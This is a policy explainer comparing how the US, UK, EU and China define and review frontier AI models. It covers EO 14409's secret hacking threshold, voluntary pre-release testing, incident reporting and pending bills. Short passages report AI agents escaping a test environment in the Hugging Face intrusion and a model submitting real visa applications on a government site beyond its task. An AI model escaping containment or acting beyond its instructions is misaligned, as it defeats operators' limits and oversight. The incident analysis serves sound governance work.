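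The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigned CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for those risks. It also warned that Americans might adopt Chinese models containing back doors or hidden foreign influence, a danger that EO 14110 did not name. The plan treated loss of control mainly as a research problem, and called for more work on interpreting and controlling models because developers understand so little of what happens inside them.

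Most of Biden's catalogue of harms therefore survived his order. What disappeared in January 2025 was the duty to report.

### One harm and a secret threshold

Trump signed EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3(a) directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

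The section uses no other criteria. It sets no minimum for compute or parameters, does not require the model to be general-purpose, and does not include risks from biology or loss of control. Read literally, it could count a small model built only for hacking as a covered frontier model and exclude the best general-purpose model in the world if that model were bad at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) points out that the order leaves the agencies to define the category, which they had until 1 August to do. CRS compares the approach to the dual-use controls on sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The purposes are similar, but Wassenaar's members publish their list, so a manufacturer can check its own laser against the specification. An AI developer can't look up the NSA's threshold, and under the order the agencies tell it only what they think appropriate.

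There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Developers train models on public text, so a published test would soon end up in their training data. A realistic test may also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, whether officials have quietly changed it, and whether the NSA treats companies alike. The published text doesn't specify whether the NSA should test a model with its safeguards on or off, although Biden's order did.

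Designation alone does not oblige a developer to do anything. Companies may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

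The government can also restrict models under export law, which doesn't depend on whether a model is "covered". Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, writes that export authority "binds when cooperation stops being enough." Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. This was the most forceful American restriction of the summer, and it didn't rely on Biden's definition or Trump's.

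The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, which it defines as protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. NSPM-11 similarly defines security as whatever preserves the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. Neither definition covers protecting people from AI, and NSPM-11 does not define AI safety.

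Control does reappear in NSPM-11, as a requirement for systems that the national security agencies adopt. These systems must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, and steerable, meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour towards given objectives. These are reasonable demands for a customer to make, but they don't cover an experimental model in a company's own laboratory, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

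A 2026 paper from China's Fudan University describes these changes in its title, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*. That description seems half right. The security agencies have certainly become more central, since the NSA now makes a judgement that no official made under Biden's order. But deregulation has not ended, since EO 14409 opens with an attack on "overly burdensome regulation" and lets companies decide whether to participate.

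The focus on hacking alone may not last. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the companies promised internal controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and controls to keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. In October, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) on the partisan site RedState, a new White House task force asked the president's science advisers to study the risks from hacking, including attacks on critical infrastructure, along with biosecurity, dual-use applications, and who controls models and answers for them. If that report is accurate, officials are again studying all three harms in Biden's definition,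 although they have not changed the definition in EO 14409. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027, based on the 120-day limit in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

### "Super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed EO 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do. Trump complained that "it's not artificial", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

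The new term, "super intelligence", covers the same technologies as the old one, "artificial intelligence". The existing statute defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, so a spam filter now officially counts as super intelligence. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. When an agency writes about "SI risk", readers will have to work out whether it means a faulty spam filter or the end of human control.

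Arnold & Porter advise most companies that the order changes very little for now. It doesn't amend any statute, place any duty on private firms, or make agencies rewrite old regulations or contracts. It could matter later because it required Trump's science adviser to send him a proposed legal definition of super intelligence by late November 2026. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition than the current one, every law that relies on the current definition could cover different products. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal.

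### Britain, the European Union and China

In November 2023, at Britain's urging, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories saw danger in highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and in some narrower models with harmful abilities. They worried about deliberate misuse and unintended loss of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation.

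Britain then built an institute to test such models but passed no law defining them. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on models that escape human control.

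The British and American governments both replaced "safety" with "security", but they meant different things by it. In Britain, Kyle meant the security of the public against people who misuse AI, which Biden's officials had classed as safety. The American definition, in NSPM-11, concerns the security of the AI itself. A government could fully achieve security in the American sense by protecting every model from theft, and still have a model that helps its customers hack hospitals.

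The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and could significantly affect the European market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much wider than any American one. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance from July 2025, lists four systemic risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

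The Act combines a compute threshold with a capability test. A model falls into the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its benchmark results, size and number of users. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike EO 14409, the Act backs these duties with fines.

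China's binding rules on AI primarily address the danger of political speech, so a model's skill at hacking is irrelevant under them. China has guidance about other dangers. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Hogue-Spears explains that they regulate the service, not the model, and apply only when a company offers generative AI to the Chinese public. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens. By April 2025 regulators had accepted filings for 346 services.

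China's guidance is closer to the American view of frontier risk. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that AI could automatically find and exploit software flaws to attack a wide range of targets. These warnings resemble EO 14110, published eleven months earlier, so closely that the similarity is probably not a coincidence. The framework also warned that future systems might replicate themselves and seek power over humans.

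Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, from September 2025, grades AI systems by their level of intelligence and scale of use. According to Hogue-Spears, it names loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers under human authority. He also quotes Xi Jinping, who in July 2026 called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control." The framework names dangers that EO 14409 leaves out, but neither it nor Xi's call binds Chinese developers, and official documents in any country describe more dangers than officials act on.

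Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could add tests of hacking ability to its filing system by writing new standards, without any new legal theory. He also argues that China's requirements are public and companies can plan for them, whereas Washington "preserves its legal deniability." He has a point about predictability, but publishing a rule doesn't make the process open, and the same system makes companies accept political censorship.

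| Definition | Harm named | Test for inclusion | Duty imposed | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, EO 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control; others possible | Capability in the definition; 10²⁶ operations for reporting, or 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Report plans, security measures and test results | Definition and thresholds; not the companies' reports |
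| US, NSM-25 (October 2024 to June 2026) | Cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour | Near the cutting edge on public benchmarks | None; voluntary testing | Definition and list of harms; not the classified tests |
| US, EO 14409 (since June 2026) | Cyberattacks | Classified test; the NSA director decides | None; voluntary access for the government | That the category exists, and who decides |
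| UK AISI (under its present name since February 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, loss of control | No legal test; the institute chooses | None; developers cooperate by agreement | Some test results |
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, at scale | Capability equal to the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Law, threshold, code of practice and a list of models, subject to trade secrets |
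| China, Interim Measures (since August 2023) | Mainly harmful or politically sensitive content | Public service able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing before launch | Rules and registered services |
| China, Framework 2.0 (since September 2025) | Includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Grading by intelligence level and scale of use | None; guidance only | The framework |

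### A modest model that is good at hacking

Suppose a small company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training a simple design takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The company then uses another 5 × 10²³ operations to train the model further in programming and security, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴. The model writes mediocre essays but can take over a simulated company network about as often as the leading models of spring 2026.

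This case is hypothetical and a little ahead of the public evidence. Kimi K3, the one open-weight model known to have finished UK AISI's range The Last Ones, has 28 times as many parameters as the model imagined here. But at the rate of algorithmic improvement that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a tenth in about 27 months, so something like this model should exist before long.

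The model fits Biden's definition because it learned from broad data, is large enough and generally useful, and could enable powerful cyberattacks. But the company would not have had to report it, because it used less than a tenth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could have changed the reporting criteria, but only after learning that models like this one were possible. If the company had distilled the same skill into a model with eight billion parameters, that model would have been too small to meet the definition.

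It is unclear whether the model meets NSM-25's definition, because it is poor at most things and so may not be near the cutting edge in overall ability. The AI Safety Institute could still have asked to test it, and the company could have refused.

EO 14409 handles the case best on paper. The NSA director can designate the model if it scores above the classified threshold, regardless of the amount of compute. But the company doesn't know the threshold and has no obligation to submit the model for testing. If it publishes the weights first, a designation would no longer prevent anyone from getting the model, although the NSA could still download and test it.

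In Europe, the company falls just below the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the presumption. The Commission could still designate the model if it concluded that the model's hacking skill amounted to capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. But the law refers to capabilities in general, so the company could argue that a mediocre all-round model doesn't qualify. The EU also counts compute used to improve a model after the main training run, so another 6 × 10²³ operations would take the total over the threshold. The company would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, whatever the extra training was for.

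UK AISI could test the model with the company's agreement, or without it after release. It might well publish the result, which would help everyone else in this example, but it could not order the company to do anything. In China, a public chatbot built on the model would probably have to pass the security assessment, mostly because of its answers about politics. If the company sold the same model only to security firms, the Interim Measures would not apply.

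### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Compute thresholds have real advantages that the example does not show. They give early warning, so officials can prepare and the developer can protect the weights, which a thief can take long before testing is finished. A company can also calculate for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and challenge an official who miscalculates. A classified test of a finished model offers none of these advantages.

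A threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, and it goes out of date. The EU's lower figure misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. That is reasonable if the duty is light, such as sending a notification, but harder to defend if the duty is months of testing. The Commission can amend its figure, but it will have to keep doing so, and each change will have opponents.

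Capability tests measure what governments worry about. Their main weakness is that they can show that a model has a capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a test network, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and a user with better tools may succeed next month. A model near the threshold therefore needs repeated testing, especially after the developer trains it further.

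Tests also become outdated, perhaps faster than compute thresholds, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy. The NSA's test will have the same problem. UK AISI said publicly that its tasks had become too easy, but the NSA's tasks are classified, so outsiders may never hear if the same happens to them. Outsiders would then not know whether a long list of covered models meant that AI had become more dangerous or that the NSA needed a harder test.

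Governments would probably do better to use compute to decide who has to notify them, and capability tests to decide who has to do anything more. The EU comes closest to this. Its rules would still depend on someone noticing the small company in the example, so governments also need a way to act on outside test results, whether from UK AISI, a university or a competitor. None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Officials can then do more good by helping organisations fix their software than by finding the right legal category for the model.

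### What a cyber-only definition leaves out

There is a decent argument for concentrating on hacking. The evidence is strongest there, an agency can run a test in hours or days, and the NSA has the expertise. A cyber test will also catch some models that are dangerous for other reasons, because the leading general-purpose models tend to be good at many things. A model that is good at network intrusion, for example, is likely to be capable in biology too.

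Specialised biological models fall outside this overlap. A model trained on genetic sequences can't hack anything, so it would score zero on the NSA's test however much it helped someone design a pathogen. Biden set a threshold of 10²³ operations for such models, but EO 14409 has no equivalent. The Action Plan addresses a later step by calling for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening makes the material harder to obtain, but it doesn't identify the models that make pathogens easier to design. CAISI may still test general-purpose models for biological risks under its 2025 instructions, but a bad result would not make a model "covered".

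Hacking tests measure only part of the risk of losing control of a model. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents got out of their test environment partly because they were good at hacking, so a hacking test does measure one thing that makes an uncontrolled model dangerous. But it doesn't measure whether a model tends to ignore its limits, so two equally skilled models would get the same score even if only one reliably stayed within its instructions. The order's review also comes too late to cover an internal test like OpenAI's. The EU has a related gap, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market.

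EO 14409 also omits AI that does AI research, whereas NSM-25 called for testing whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. A model could be excellent at designing training methods but only average at breaking into networks, and it would mainly speed up the arrival of a more dangerous model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and then to give companies that cross one incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They aren't sure that slowing such research would do more good than harm, and they worry about clumsy regulation. But they argue that the government won't have the option later unless it prepares now. A test of hacking ability would not show the government when to use that option.

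## How does the US government check models before release?

No federal law requires an American company to show the government an AI model before releasing it. Several leading developers nevertheless let federal testers examine their models first, under voluntary arrangements that the government has mostly kept secret.

### The review under EO 14409

Trump called off an earlier signing of the order because, he said, he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed in June 2026 asks little of developers. Under section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, a review goes like this:

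1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using the classified test of hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which use their early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
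5. The developer releases the model. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the section as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, not before its public release. The order sets no minimum length for the next stage, when the partners have the model but the public does not. That stage probably matters more for defence, because a bank or software company can use the model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers get it.

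The order also doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. They can warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, on what grounds officials may extend them, or what happens when they run out. A developer that thinks officials are being slow or unfair can't sue under the order, because section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable in court.

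Companies still have reasons to take part. They can tell customers that a model went through a government security review. De Mooy suspects they have also concluded that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The June restriction on two Anthropic models also gave developers some idea of what else the government can do if they decline a review. But the Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results.

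### The clearing house

Knowing that a model can break into hospitals' systems does little to protect them unless someone fixes their software. Section 2(d) of the order therefore required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house by 2 July, working with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the cyber defence agency CISA. The clearing house coordinates software scanning so that teams don't duplicate work or leave programs unchecked. It also confirms reported flaws are real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them.

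The clearing house started in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, and its industry partners and their terms remain undisclosed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. A separate part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are the most likely to fall behind attackers, so this may prove to be one of the order's more useful provisions.

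Funding is a problem because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearing house for 2027. The Service is also concerned that gathering sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems gives attackers a target. A list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be especially useful to them.

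Companies also need legal protection to share what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If Congress lets it lapse, company lawyers will have a reason to withhold the information that the clearing house depends on.

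### What CAISI did before, and what it does now

CAISI was testing models well before the order. Under its first agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Edwards (2026) reports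 in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI is also working on standards for AI agents and on ways to evaluate a system while keeping the data confidential.

A month later, EO 14409 gave the leading role to the NSA. The order does not mention CAISI. It has the agencies consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the review, but does not list the department among those the NSA director consults before deciding whether a model is covered. The order does not cancel CAISI's agreements, so a developer may have to deal with both the NSA and CAISI.

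De Mooy wrote in August that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. The claim is second-hand and unconfirmed. CAISI has still published other documents since then. In October it worked with the NSA and CISA to issue guidance on AI incidents. On 24 November, now renamed CAISSI, it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Both documents concern methods rather than findings about particular models, so they don't show that the claim was wrong.

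### The framework nobody has published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the hacking test classified but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. An official replied that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

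Outsiders know the scope of the government's review only second-hand. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering certain models whose code the developers do not release. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

If both accounts are right, the review skips open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese and unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but that doesn't justify exempting an American company that plans to publish its weights.

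Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose which models were reviewed or what the results were, so few reviewed models are publicly known. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra. He called the process "productive" but did not say whether the testers had asked for any changes. Before the framework existed, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved users for two weeks. De Mooy said in August that roughly 100 organisations had been approved and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

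### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. In its complaint, the group calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

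The government answered on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. But it had to describe each record in an index, which is now some of the best public evidence of how the review works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site, gives the main entries. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

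The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished writing the rules for it. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that developers propose some of their own customers and the government clears them. This process is quick, but it favours organisations that already buy from a leading AI company. A small water utility that has never been a customer may not be considered.

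Protect Democracy argues that the administration built the review without legal authority. The government cited only one record on that point, a draft executive order from May. The argument is fairly weak if the review is really voluntary, because an agency doesn't usually need a statute to accept a company's invitation. It is stronger if companies take part because they fear the consequences of refusing. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November.

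### Does the secrecy make sense?

The best argument for secrecy is that published test tasks could end up in training data, and a developer could use them to train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from them which attacks American officials worry about and which ones they have overlooked.

The Semafor columnist makes a different case for tolerating secrecy. He thinks the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which any government would keep private. He also thinks critics overestimate how much the government is hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades to become reliable. But engineers could learn from other people's crashes only if they heard about them, so the comparison seems to me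 to favour publishing more.

Critics worry most about officials' discretion, since outsiders can't check whether they treat companies alike. Allen accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI developers that set limits on the use of their technology. TecnoAndroid adds that after a serious incident, the public can't know whether the tests were out of date, the review was unfinished or somebody skipped the checks.

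Export controls offer a possible compromise. De Mooy points out that for decades the government published its thresholds, such as encryption key lengths and performance figures for computer hardware, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how the government tested anything.

This applies only partly to AI, because a model's specifications don't show how well it can hack, whereas an exporter could count the bits in a key. A public threshold would have to be either an amount of training compute, which is a crude guide, or a written description of what a model can do. People could disagree about whether a borderline model fits a written description. Still, OpenAI publishes one for its "Critical" level, and a developer reading something similar from the NSA could make a decent guess about whether its model would qualify.

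The encryption rules also show why a public threshold is worth having. Because the 40-bit limit was public, everyone could see when it had gone out of date.

Secrecy is therefore justified for the test's tasks and perhaps for the exact pass mark, but there is little case for it in the rest of the framework. The order called for terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners, and publishing a deadline or a non-disclosure clause wouldn't help a developer train a model to cheat on the test. The government nevertheless told Protect Democracy that it could not release even part of the seven pages. De Mooy proposes several changes that wouldn't reveal any test questions. She wants the government to publish a fixed list of possible outcomes, give written reasons, allow appeals and let a model go ahead by default when time runs out. She also asks for yearly figures on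 how many models officials reviewed and how long they took.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

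The research centres would be only partly independent, since they depend on the department the NSA belongs to. They would probably be good at catching technical mistakes but less good at resisting political pressure. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would cost very little and do more than the centres to reduce favouritism. The customer lists could stay confidential, because the government can explain how it chooses partners without naming them.

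### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The review concerns models that are approaching release, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. For that kind of risk the White House has relied on companies to police themselves. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the single page commits them to four layers of control:

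- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord's design is sensible, and it covers the training stage, which EO 14409 does not. But the Accord is voluntary, and its text only suggests that it may make sense to turn the promises into law "over time". Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, is not among the six signatories. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is legally risky for competitors. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

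Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a senior defence official; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

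Under its charter, the Force reviews the risks of AI and how companies report incidents, then recommends improvements that agencies can make with their existing powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risk. A 120-day period began when the Force adopted the charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027, slightly later than if the period had started with Trump's announcement, and the Force's work may be extended.

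Its first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported the episode itself and that the department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Michael in charge of designing a way to do so. Its first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so for now the demand depends on whatever pressure the White House can apply.

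The day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, that counts as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The visa applications and the Hugging Face intrusion both appear to fit the definition. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their containment, and the summer's incidents support that advice.

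At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents. The Force also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal trouble. Incident reporting needs to improve, because AI companies disclosed several of this year's incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

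### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The most direct proposal in Congress is the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November. Under its terms, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model can hack or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

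If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This is close to the default that De Mooy wants, and it would protect companies from indefinite delay. But an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by not finishing its review in time, so the bill's effectiveness would depend on its funding.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make it much harder to stop a release. It would require testing, safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. But only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes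 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause because two of its models were restricted in June, though a judge would also provide the outside check that EO 14409 lacks.

Other proposals are less settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps build new AI, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues,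 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas could reach a final bill. Members still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and he could veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so to override a veto they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every member voted.

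## Does staying ahead make the United States safer?

Both recent administrations have treated American leadership in AI as a security measure in itself. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had "leadership" in its title, and Jay Clayton, who chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said that "The risk of not being first is high." Officials seldom explain why being first should reduce the danger. The argument seems to run like this:

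1. Somebody will build AI with dangerous capabilities, whether or not the United States does.
2. The country with the best models meets those capabilities first.
3. Its defenders then have some time to prepare before rivals and criminals catch up.
4. A country that is ahead can afford to be careful, and can set rules that others follow.
5. The United States can keep its lead.

People can accept some of these premises without the others. Someone who doubts only the fifth will still want to use the lead while it lasts. But if they reject the first, they will think American developers are creating the danger they then have to stay ahead of.

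### Would somebody else build it anyway?

At least one company outside the United States already has an AI model with strong hacking abilities. On 14 August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

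It is less obvious that Z.ai would have got there by August without American help. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese ones. The committee wants to punish the extraction and build an American open-weight alternative. But its finding also supports the view that the United States is partly driving the race. If Chinese developers learn from American models, each American advance speeds up the next Chinese one, and slowing American development would slow Chinese development too.

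Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI. Their best evidence is that when Washington approved limited exports of the H200, a better chip than any Chinese labs can buy at home, Beijing discouraged the labs from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips. They think a country trying to maximise its models' capability above all else would have taken the better chip.

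That is decent evidence against a sprint, but a government that expected a long race and didn't want to depend on its rival for hardware would also have refused. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to China's compulsory filing system, which more than 700 models had gone through by the end of 2025. The system shows that Beijing will put up with some delay, but it mainly polices political content, so it doesn't show that Beijing is cautious about hacking or weapons.

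The first premise probably holds in a weaker form. Chinese developers would reach these capabilities eventually, but they would take longer if American companies weren't going first and selling access to the results.

### How long is the lead?

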